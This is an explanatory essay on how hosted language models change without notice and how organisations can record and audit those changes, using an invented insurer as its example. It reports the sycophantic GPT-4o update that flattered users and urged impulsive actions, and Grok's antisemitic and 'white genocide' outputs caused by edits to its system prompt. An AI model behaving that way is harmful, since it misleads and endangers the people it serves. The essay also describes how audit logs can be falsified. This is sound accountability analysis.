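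Model names can confuse even developers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether it was safe to move from gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which OpenAI was retiring, to gpt-5-mini. Another user replied that the short name was an alias for the same model. OpenAI's retirement list now gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026, so switching would not have avoided the shutdown.

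### The ChatGPT study of 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in vendors' models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large differences, some of which looked like sharp declines. In the coding test, for example, far fewer of GPT-4's answers ran as submitted in June than in March.

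Critics pointed out that part of this "drift" was a change of format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the answer as a failure even if the code itself was sound. Chen and his coauthors also compared versions that were explicitly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes, so this was not a case of secret changes to a fixed model.

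The criticism is right about the model's ability to write code, but a change of format can still change the outcome of a case. Suppose the insurer's software refuses a claim when the model's reply begins with "refuse" and pays it otherwise. If a new version writes "Decision: refuse" instead, the software will pay every claim, even though the model's judgment hasn't changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

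The best-known update that OpenAI has withdrawn is a version of GPT-4o that it began giving ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Two of ICE's January 2014 edits likewise changed some people's ratings only in combination.

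OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. Like Facebook's canaries, the trial could reveal only problems that it measured, and a trial that measures whether people like a model's answers will tend to pass a model that flatters them.

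The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users went through three changes in about five days, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the original update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to tell users about updates even when they seem subtle, and to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch.

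The report is a good change record in many respects, because it covers the tests, the dissent and the reason for the final choice. But it attributes that choice to "we", and OpenAI wrote it after a public failure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Vendors never publish an account like this for most of their updates.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August 2025, faults in the software around the model degraded Claude's answers.

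*A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first fault to 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A separate misconfiguration corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models between 25 August and 2 September. A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips that run it, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

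Pinning a snapshot would not have protected customers from these faults, because the weights were not the problem. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to find the bugs. Those controls protect customers' data, including an insurer's claim files, so loosening them to speed up diagnosis would weaken that protection. The published figures, including the 16% peak, do not show how many answers were wrong.

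Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that caused further problems in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One was an edit to the system prompt. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the screen appear frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn instead, which made Claude seem forgetful. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

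LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the tool for seven weeks. The accusation is fair given that users spent weeks wondering whether they were at fault, but it is less fair about the change to reasoning effort, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the product. The degradation also affected customers who had built their own agents on Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, but not those who called the models directly through the API.

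### Two audits of vendors' disclosures

Vendors' long safety reports may not let a customer check what it is getting. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It checked whether each one identified the exact version it had evaluated, showed API users which version was serving them, and explained when a change in behavior would prompt a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 did all three. The paper also reports small tests in which behavior varied with the host, the language and the date.

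Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. These are some of their counts:

| What the vendor publishes or allows | Vendors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of names that customers can pin to a snapshot | 5 |
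| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Only three or four vendors (the study gives both figures) document changes in the behavior of individual versions, so customers are much more likely to read about a new product than about a change to the one they use. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its results come from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", without a mapping from these names to gpt-5-2025-08-07, the version in OpenAI's API.

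One person did the scoring, though a coauthor then checked the evidence. The scores measure only what outsiders can see, so a vendor with excellent private records could score badly. Still, better disclosure is possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so customers can later confirm they are using an identical version.

The insurer would learn little about how the model handles claims from its safety report, even if the report described exactly the model being served. Vendors test for things like dangerous advice, not for whether a model rejects honest policyholders' claims. The insurer needs a reliable version identifier mainly to know when to run its own tests.

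### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also look for changes themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues found that these numbers can reveal a change too small to show up in the text:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
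2. Repeat the request to collect a batch of replies, ten in their experiments, and do the same at a later date.
3. For each token, average its log probability within each batch.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences. This gives the test statistic, S.
5. Pool the replies from both batches, split them at random into two new batches, and recalculate S. Do this many times.
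6. Count how often the random splits produce an S at least as large as the real one. If they rarely do, the model has probably changed.

With n tokens, whose averages are a₁ to aₙ in the earlier batch and b₁ to bₙ in the later one, the fourth step is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their averages move from −0.50 to −0.58 and from −1.20 to −1.10. The differences are 0.08 and 0.10, so S is 0.09. Whether 0.09 is large depends on the random splits. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because the servers process requests in groups and other customers' requests slightly affect the arithmetic.

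Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights based on one example conversation. A lighter kind of fine-tuning, which alters far fewer numbers, was hard for every method to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, and asking the model 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is modest. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year cost 14 cents with log-probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

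They then checked 189 live models from ten API providers every hour for more than four months, flagging only very large jumps in S to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can download them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. No vendor confirmed a specific change, so the 37 are inferences.

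The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working connections on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra. A positive result also doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. One step of fine-tuning would probably change none of the insurer's claim decisions, while a new content filter that didn't affect the reply to "x" might change thousands.

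### Keeping a test that can be run again

To find out whether outcomes have changed, the insurer needs a replay. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from a test set, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes under the two versions. If 120 of 10,000 past claims get different outcomes, D is 0.012. The same version of a language model can also give different answers to the same claim, so the insurer should first run the old version twice and count how many outcomes change.

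The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers whose findings depend on a hosted model publish a "drift-audit artifact". It would contain a few tests of behavior that should stay constant (such as the format of a reply, or which requests the model refuses), a machine-readable record of the model and settings, and a script for rerunning the tests. The proposal is meant for scientific papers, but an insurer could keep the same materials. The format test would have caught the reply that began with "Decision:". To catch a change in judgment, the insurer would need to add real claims to the tests.

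Such a test can detect a later change by comparison with saved answers, but a full replay needs access to both versions, and customers lose access to the old one when the vendor retires it. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching, and the notice period may be their only chance to do so. After 14 January 2027, an insurer will ordinarily be unable to rerun an appealed claim on GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. That would not let them replay decisions made during a serving fault, because nobody is likely to preserve the faulty setup.

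### Speed, stability and notice

Vendors have good reasons to change a model without waiting for their customers' consent. When people discover a way to make a model give dangerous answers, others can use it until the vendor fixes the model. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days only because it could change the model for everyone at once. Old versions also occupy expensive computers, and a vendor that supports many of them has to fix each new problem many times.

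These reasons justify fast changes better than they justify unannounced ones. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system for updating guardrails, the filters that detect attacks on a language model. Engineers leave each released version unchanged and run new versions beside it. A central program sends each customer's requests to the right version, so engineers can release an update quickly without changing how the filters behave for existing customers. Filters are probably much cheaper to keep than whole models, though, and a customer that stays with an old filter remains open to attacks the new one would stop.

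Customers mostly ask for a chance to test. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports that technology executives advise retesting when models change, but customers can't retest after a change they don't know about. LeadDev argues that developers need a signal during an incident rather than an explanation weeks later. The vendor's terms may also restrict testing. Cohere's terms forbid using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", which could be read to cover an insurer's comparison of two models, although the clause is presumably aimed at Cohere's rivals.

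Abraham and Bucknall suggest a three-level compromise. A vendor would repeat its full evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusals, update its documentation when behavior drifts past a set limit, and log any change to components such as filters, routing or system prompts within a fixed period. Logging a change afterwards resembles how ITIL treats emergency changes. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist the cost and the loss of flexibility, and they warn that a vendor could tune its model to the tests that set the limits.

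### Whether accepting updates is a decision

If the insurer uses an alias and the vendor points it to a different model, the insurer may refuse more people even though none of its employees changed anything that day. Whether the insurer decided to refuse those people depends on what choices it had.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits problems that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Another is "ownership without liability", the software industry's habit of disclaiming responsibility in terms that customers accept with a click. The paper also draws on Mark Bovens, who had studied the Dutch agencies, to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. On this view, an organization can be accountable for harm it didn't directly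 cause, for instance because it can explain what happened.

That fits the insurer well. A refused claimant has a contract with the insurer and probably doesn't know the vendor exists. The insurer can explain the refusal, correct it and pay, so it should answer to the claimant even when the vendor caused the error. Whether the insurer can recover the money from the vendor is a separate question.

An organization can be answerable for a change it did not decide on. An insurer that chose an alias when a snapshot was available decided to let the vendor choose its models. This resembles advance approval of a standard change, but without the limit to low-risk changes. The vendor chose the new version without knowing that it would decide insurance claims, and nobody involved knew both what was changing and whom it would affect.

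It is much harder to call the change the insurer's decision if the insurer had pinned a snapshot and a serving fault altered the results, as happened to Anthropic's customers in 2025. Model retirement falls in between, because the vendor forces the insurer to leave the old model, but the insurer picks the new one and usually has months to compare them. An insurer that switches without replaying past claims through the new model has chosen not to find out which claims will be decided differently.

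Some customers have little choice, because the vendor offers no dated version or won't negotiate its terms. They can still test the model regularly and record who agreed to rely on it. If the insurer logged the selection of the alias, that entry may be the only one with an employee's name, however many models later decide claims under that alias.

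## Prompt changes and the design of audit trails for language models, 2025 to 2026

An organization that rents a language model usually can't edit the model, but it can edit the system prompt. Suppose the invented insurer uses its prompt to tell the model to refuse claims that show "clear signs of fraud", and a claims manager deletes the word "clear". The insurer may now refuse thousands more people, even though the model and its name haven't changed.

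Organizations easily leave prompts out of change control because prompts don't look like software. They are plain text, so a claims manager or a lawyer can rewrite one without a programmer. The effects of a rewrite are also harder to predict than those of a new threshold, because nobody can tell from the wording how many claimants will be worse off if the word "clear" is removed.

### Three changes to Grok's prompt

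xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures of this kind in 2025. All involved the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to TechYes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an unnamed employee, formerly of OpenAI, for changing the prompt without approval. In a post that has since disappeared, Babuschkin wrote that the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them.

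The next change came on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South Africa race relations freakout*, that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had circumvented it.

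xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review. It also said it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. But it did not disclose who had made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* noted that people were skeptical and wondered why one company had so many rogue employees. Calling a change "unauthorized" tells outsiders that it had no approver, but not who wrote it or why.

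xAI also blamed the May edit when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed 6 million Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. To check that explanation, an investigator would have to put the same question to Grok many times with and without the edit.

In July xAI blamed a software update instead of an employee. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that supplied Grok's bot on X restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 similarly came from a disused function that the firm had left on its servers.

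xAI searched for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes. It identified three lines, which Willison quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer might well have approved the last two, since a company could give the same advice to its customer service staff. In threads that already contained hate speech, xAI found, the lines led Grok to reinforce it.

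The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model. Both explanations can be true, since the same three lines might have done little harm in a model with stronger safety training. A record of the prompt change alone would therefore leave out part of the cause.

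### What the published prompts left out

By July, xAI had been publishing its prompts for almost two months, but they didn't help outsiders find the fault because the lines xAI later blamed were missing from them. Before the company explained itself, Willison read the published prompt and reasonably guessed that other lines had caused the trouble, including one that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called the company's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

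Publishing the prompt worked better a few days later. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI added a line to the prompt telling it to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The edit appeared on GitHub, so Willison could quote the new wording.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) listed the repository's contents, which included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as text that xAI inserts before the instructions of customers who use Grok through its API. If the insurer used Grok through the API, that text could affect its claim decisions without appearing in its own prompt.

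The repository seems to have had no updates after that. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last change as six months old. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged during that time or stopped publishing the changes, and the repository can't show which.

*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, April 2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. The company also keeps old versions, which show that it wrote a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and updated it in January 2026. But *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic does not do this for Claude Code, where a prompt edit was one of the changes behind the quality problems of spring 2026.

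### How an audit trail would work

Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University propose a more systematic record in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. In one of their invented examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model and prompt were live that day, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix, but the answers are scattered across test records, configuration files and emails.

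Their audit trail would collect this information in one chronological log. Small pieces of software called emitters, attached to the tools that train, deploy and run the model, write an entry whenever something relevant happens. People write the entries that record a judgment. These are some of the event types:

| Stage | Events that the trail records |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | Start of fine-tuning, evaluation, saved version of the model |
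| Deployment | Start and completion of a deployment, change in who receives it, change in serving configuration |
| Operation | Data about requests and responses, triggered guardrail, detected drift, opened or resolved incident |
| Decisions by people, at any stage | Approval, risk waiver, attestation |

The last row distinguishes the proposal from most technical logs. The audit trail records an approval, which on an ordinary ticket may be just a ticked box, as a separate event with its own time, owner, reason, scope and links to evidence, so an auditor can check whether it came before or after the change it covers. A risk waiver records that somebody allowed a team to skip a usual control, for a limited time or purpose. Without it, an auditor who found no test results couldn't tell whether the team had permission to skip the test or had forgotten it. An attestation is a formal statement,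 for example that an evaluation is complete.

All events share a set of core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and free-form details. Each event also carries two hashes, its own and the previous event's, which link the events into a chain:

hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of event n, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous event, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If somebody alters an old event, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next event, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

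Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log could alter an event and recalculate every hash after it, or remove the latest events and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. An auditor who holds an independent copy of a recent hash can detect both kinds of tampering.

### One prompt change in the trail

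The insurer's deletion of the word "clear" could produce these entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Event | Time | Type | Actor | Details | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5101 | 4 May, 10:12 | Evaluation | Test program | Prompts 14 and 15 on 10,000 past car claims: 120 outcomes differ | 7c1e | a94f |
| 5102 | 4 May, 14:30 | Risk waiver | Compliance manager | Prompt 15 may run without legal review until 18 May | a94f | 03bd |
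| 5103 | 4 May, 15:05 | Approval | Head of claims | Prompt 15 for car claims only, to reduce fraud losses; see 5101 and 5102 | 03bd | e660 |
| 5104 | 5 May, 09:00 | Configuration change | Deployment program | Prompt 15 replaces prompt 14 for car claims | e660 | 51d2 |

This record is far better than the single row the insurer kept for its threshold. The head of claims knew that 1.2% of past car claims would come out differently, and an auditor can see that no lawyer had read the new prompt when it went live. The record includes the count of 120 flipped cases because the insurer chose to run a replay. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include evaluation results and their scope, but they don't require such a count.

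The audit trail does not record the claims manager who deleted the word. Its core fields allow one actor per event, and separate entries here name who approved the change and who executed it, but not who wrote it. The insurer could fix this by logging the writing of prompt 15 as an event, which would matter even more if an AI assistant had suggested the wording.

The insurer also has to store the deployment identifier with each case decision to connect the trail to individual claimants. An auditor could then list every car claim decided under prompt 15 and replay those claims under prompt 14.

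Such a trail would probably have quickly exposed the February and May edits at xAI as configuration changes with no matching approval. The proposal also lets an organization require an approval before any deployment is complete. But someone who can bypass a code review may also be able to bypass an emitter, unless the monitored route is the only way to change the prompt.

The July failure would have been harder to catch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging an identifier for the prompt template, but an update to other code might add old instructions without changing that identifier. Logging a hash of the complete text sent to the model, excluding the user's post, would have been much more likely to show a change at 11 p.m. on 7 July.

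### What the Brown researchers built

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the parts of the proposed design can work together. It logs training runs and requests to a server, and staff can enter approvals, waivers and attestations by typing commands. Another function checks the hash chain and reports the first mismatch. The library covers only part of the design and doesn't control who can read the log.

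The library shows that a programmer can add such a trail with little code. Whether it would help a real investigation is unknown, because both of the paper's cases are invented. Ojewale and colleagues leave later studies to examine how auditors and regulators would use a trail and whether having one changes how people behave. They also acknowledge that a busy system could generate millions of records and that a sequence of events doesn't establish a cause. If refusals rose on 5 May, investigators would suspect the new prompt first, but the insurer might also have received a batch of fraudulent claims that day.

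### Records of the organization

The audit trail builds on reviewability, a broader idea that Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh set out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They took it from English administrative law, under which judges usually ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. A judge can often answer that without understanding how an official's mind works. Similarly, a reviewer can learn a lot about an automated decision without understanding how the model works internally, if the organization kept records of how it chose, built and used the system.

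Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The records they describe start before there is any software to attach an emitter to, and include the reasons for wanting a system, minutes of board meetings, consultants' reports, impact assessments and contracts with suppliers. These records would include the consultant's slide that first suggested a threshold of 0.75 to the insurer. They would also include any message explaining why xAI once wanted Grok to be unafraid of offending people, an explanation that a log of prompt versions would not contain.

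Ojewale and colleagues partly address this, since their trail records who selected a base model and for what purpose. But it works best for decisions that somebody enters as a formal event. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting opacity" that arises when people don't think to record something because they don't realize it will matter later.

They also warn that incomplete records can mislead a reviewer about where a problem lies. Willison, for example, guessed wrong about Grok from a real prompt history that left out the responsible lines. An organization that records everything can also bury the important entry among thousands of trivial ones. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. A court, a regulator and a refused claimant would need different extracts from the insurer's trail.

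### How staff adapt to records

An audit trail can be complete and unaltered and still give a false picture, because people know it exists. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

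An append-only log that covered the altered data would deal with that trick, because it would keep both the change and the reversal. It is much less useful against false entries, because the hash chain would preserve them along with the true ones. The head of claims might agree to prompt 15 in a corridor and type a respectable reason afterwards. A team might describe a change of policy as a correction to the wording, or replay several samples of past claims and log only the one with the fewest flipped cases.

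The survey doesn't show how common such evasion is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform and relied on their reports about coworkers. The questions covered many kinds of records, including customer data and error logs, not only changes in AI systems. Some of the 23 may have been describing open complaints, and one respondent thought employees evaded the records because they weren't good with technology.

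Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 considered the changes positive. One said that employees had become more serious about documenting what mattered. The survey is a reason to check an audit trail against other evidence, such as the prompt running on the server or an interview with the person who approved it, but it doesn't justify going without a trail.

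How the organization uses the records probably affects how honestly people keep them. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If the insurer ranks managers by how many waivers they request, it will soon see fewer waivers, but not necessarily fewer skipped reviews. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict using such records to watch workers. That restriction can't be absolute, since an investigator who wants to know who approved a harmful prompt has to look at what a particular employee did.

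### Privacy and trade secrets

An audit trail for claim decisions can become a second copy of the claim files, including their medical reports and bank details. An append-only log makes this worse, because deleting one claimant's data from an old entry would break the chain. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under tighter access controls. The insurer could then delete a file when the law required it without breaking the chain.

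However, it could not replay the deleted claim. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognize. Deleting the images protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. The insurer faces the same conflict, since it needs old claims, including those it refused, to measure what a new prompt does.

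Companies also worry about exposing their methods. One survey respondent feared that leaked records could help competitors. Fraudsters who saw the insurer's prompt could write claims that avoid the signs it lists. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, for records that cross company boundaries, each company publish a signed reference to an event with a few harmless details, such as a version number and a hash, and keep the text private.

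With such a reference, the insurer could later show a court the prompt that was in force on 5 May, and the court could confirm that its hash matched the one published at the time. A claimant deciding whether to appeal would learn from the reference that the prompt had changed, but not that the insurer had stopped requiring the signs of fraud to be clear.

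## Which changes the law requires to be assessed or recorded, 2011 to 2026

The Brown researchers' audit trail is only a proposal that an insurer can ignore. But in some industries, regulators expect firms to assess certain changes, record them or put a qualified person in charge of them. Public agencies may have to give the public notice and a chance to comment, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers changes that affect a public company's accounts. Rules for US banks, securities trading, medical devices and AI systems in the European Union more directly address how a firm should change a model or an algorithm. They differ on which changes count, who has to assess them and whether the firm must name anyone responsible.

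### Bank models under SR 11-7 and its successor

For 15 years the main US guidance on bank models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is known as SR 11-7, after a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011. It applied to methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Under the guidance, a bank should validate a model before using it, and again before making a material change to its structure or technique. The validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model. Only approved staff should be able to alter the code, and a log should record every alteration.

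The guidance also recommended running an adjusted model alongside the original and comparing both sets of forecasts with outcomes. This resembles a replay, but it shows which version predicts better and does not identify the applicants who would get a different answer. A new credit model could be more accurate overall and still reject thousands of people the old one would have accepted, and the bank would not have to count them.

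According to the guidance, frequent overrides often mean that a model needs revision. ICE drew the same conclusion when it edited its detention tool to match its supervisors' decisions. But banks were also supposed to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out, a step that ICE seems to have skipped.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, whose text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is shorter and asks for less:

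| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changes | Validate material changes first; log all changes to code | Validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes; no mention of a log |
| People | Model inventory may name those responsible for development and validation | Bank identifies those responsible for key activities |
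| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The 2026 guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies say the old guidance needed to reflect differences between banks. This is reasonable, since a bank with three simple models doesn't need the same procedures as one with three thousand. But a log of code changes does not seem too much to expect of the largest banks, many of which presumably still keep one.

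Neither version makes clear whether a cut-off is part of the model. Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has a 6% chance of default, and the bank refuses everyone above 5%. The bank could call the 5% limit a simple rule, and the 2026 guidance excludes rule-based software that has no statistical theory behind its design or use. An examiner could reply that the limit makes sense only because of the model's estimates.

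The guidance excludes generative AI more clearly. A bank that replaced its credit model with a language model would take its credit decisions outside the guidance. The agencies call generative AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

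### Trading algorithms and the people behind them

Rules for automated trading come closer to requiring firms to identify who made a change. In the EU, the technical standard RTS 6 has applied to investment firms since 3 January 2018. A person chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it, according to Better Regulation's *Article 11 Management of material changes*. Larger changes require a deeper review. The firm must also have procedures for telling its traders, compliance staff and risk managers about changes to what its systems do.

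Article 5 of the standard also requires a designated person to authorize each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

That is a better record than most described so far, because it separates the approver from the person who made the change. But "made" could mean either devising a strategy or typing it in. Under the standard, the firm also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material.

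The United States instead chose to license the people responsible. In April 2016 the SEC (2016) approved a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Employees of brokerage firms must now register as securities traders if they are "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work from day to day. According to National Law Review's *NASD Rule 1032(f)*, the requirement took effect on 30 January 2017, and these employees must pass the Series 57 exam. FINRA has since moved the requirement to its Rule 1220.

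The reasoning, as ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016) summarized it, is that people conceive and build every algorithm, so they should be qualified and easy to identify if it does harm. FINRA gave examples of where the lines fall:

| Situation | Who must register |
|---|---|
| One employee designs the strategy, writes the code and controls later changes | That employee |
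| A head trader specifies a strategy and a lead developer's team builds it | The head trader and the lead developer, but not junior programmers |
| An outside company builds a strategy to order | The employee who directs the outside company |
| A firm buys a finished algorithm and leaves it alone | The employee who monitors its performance |

A significant modification is generally any change to the code that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Switching to another supplier of market data usually doesn't count, but changing the index that a strategy uses as its benchmark usually does. Replacing the index might take a single line, so even a small edit may count as significant. It is less clear whether FINRA would treat a number in a settings table as code.

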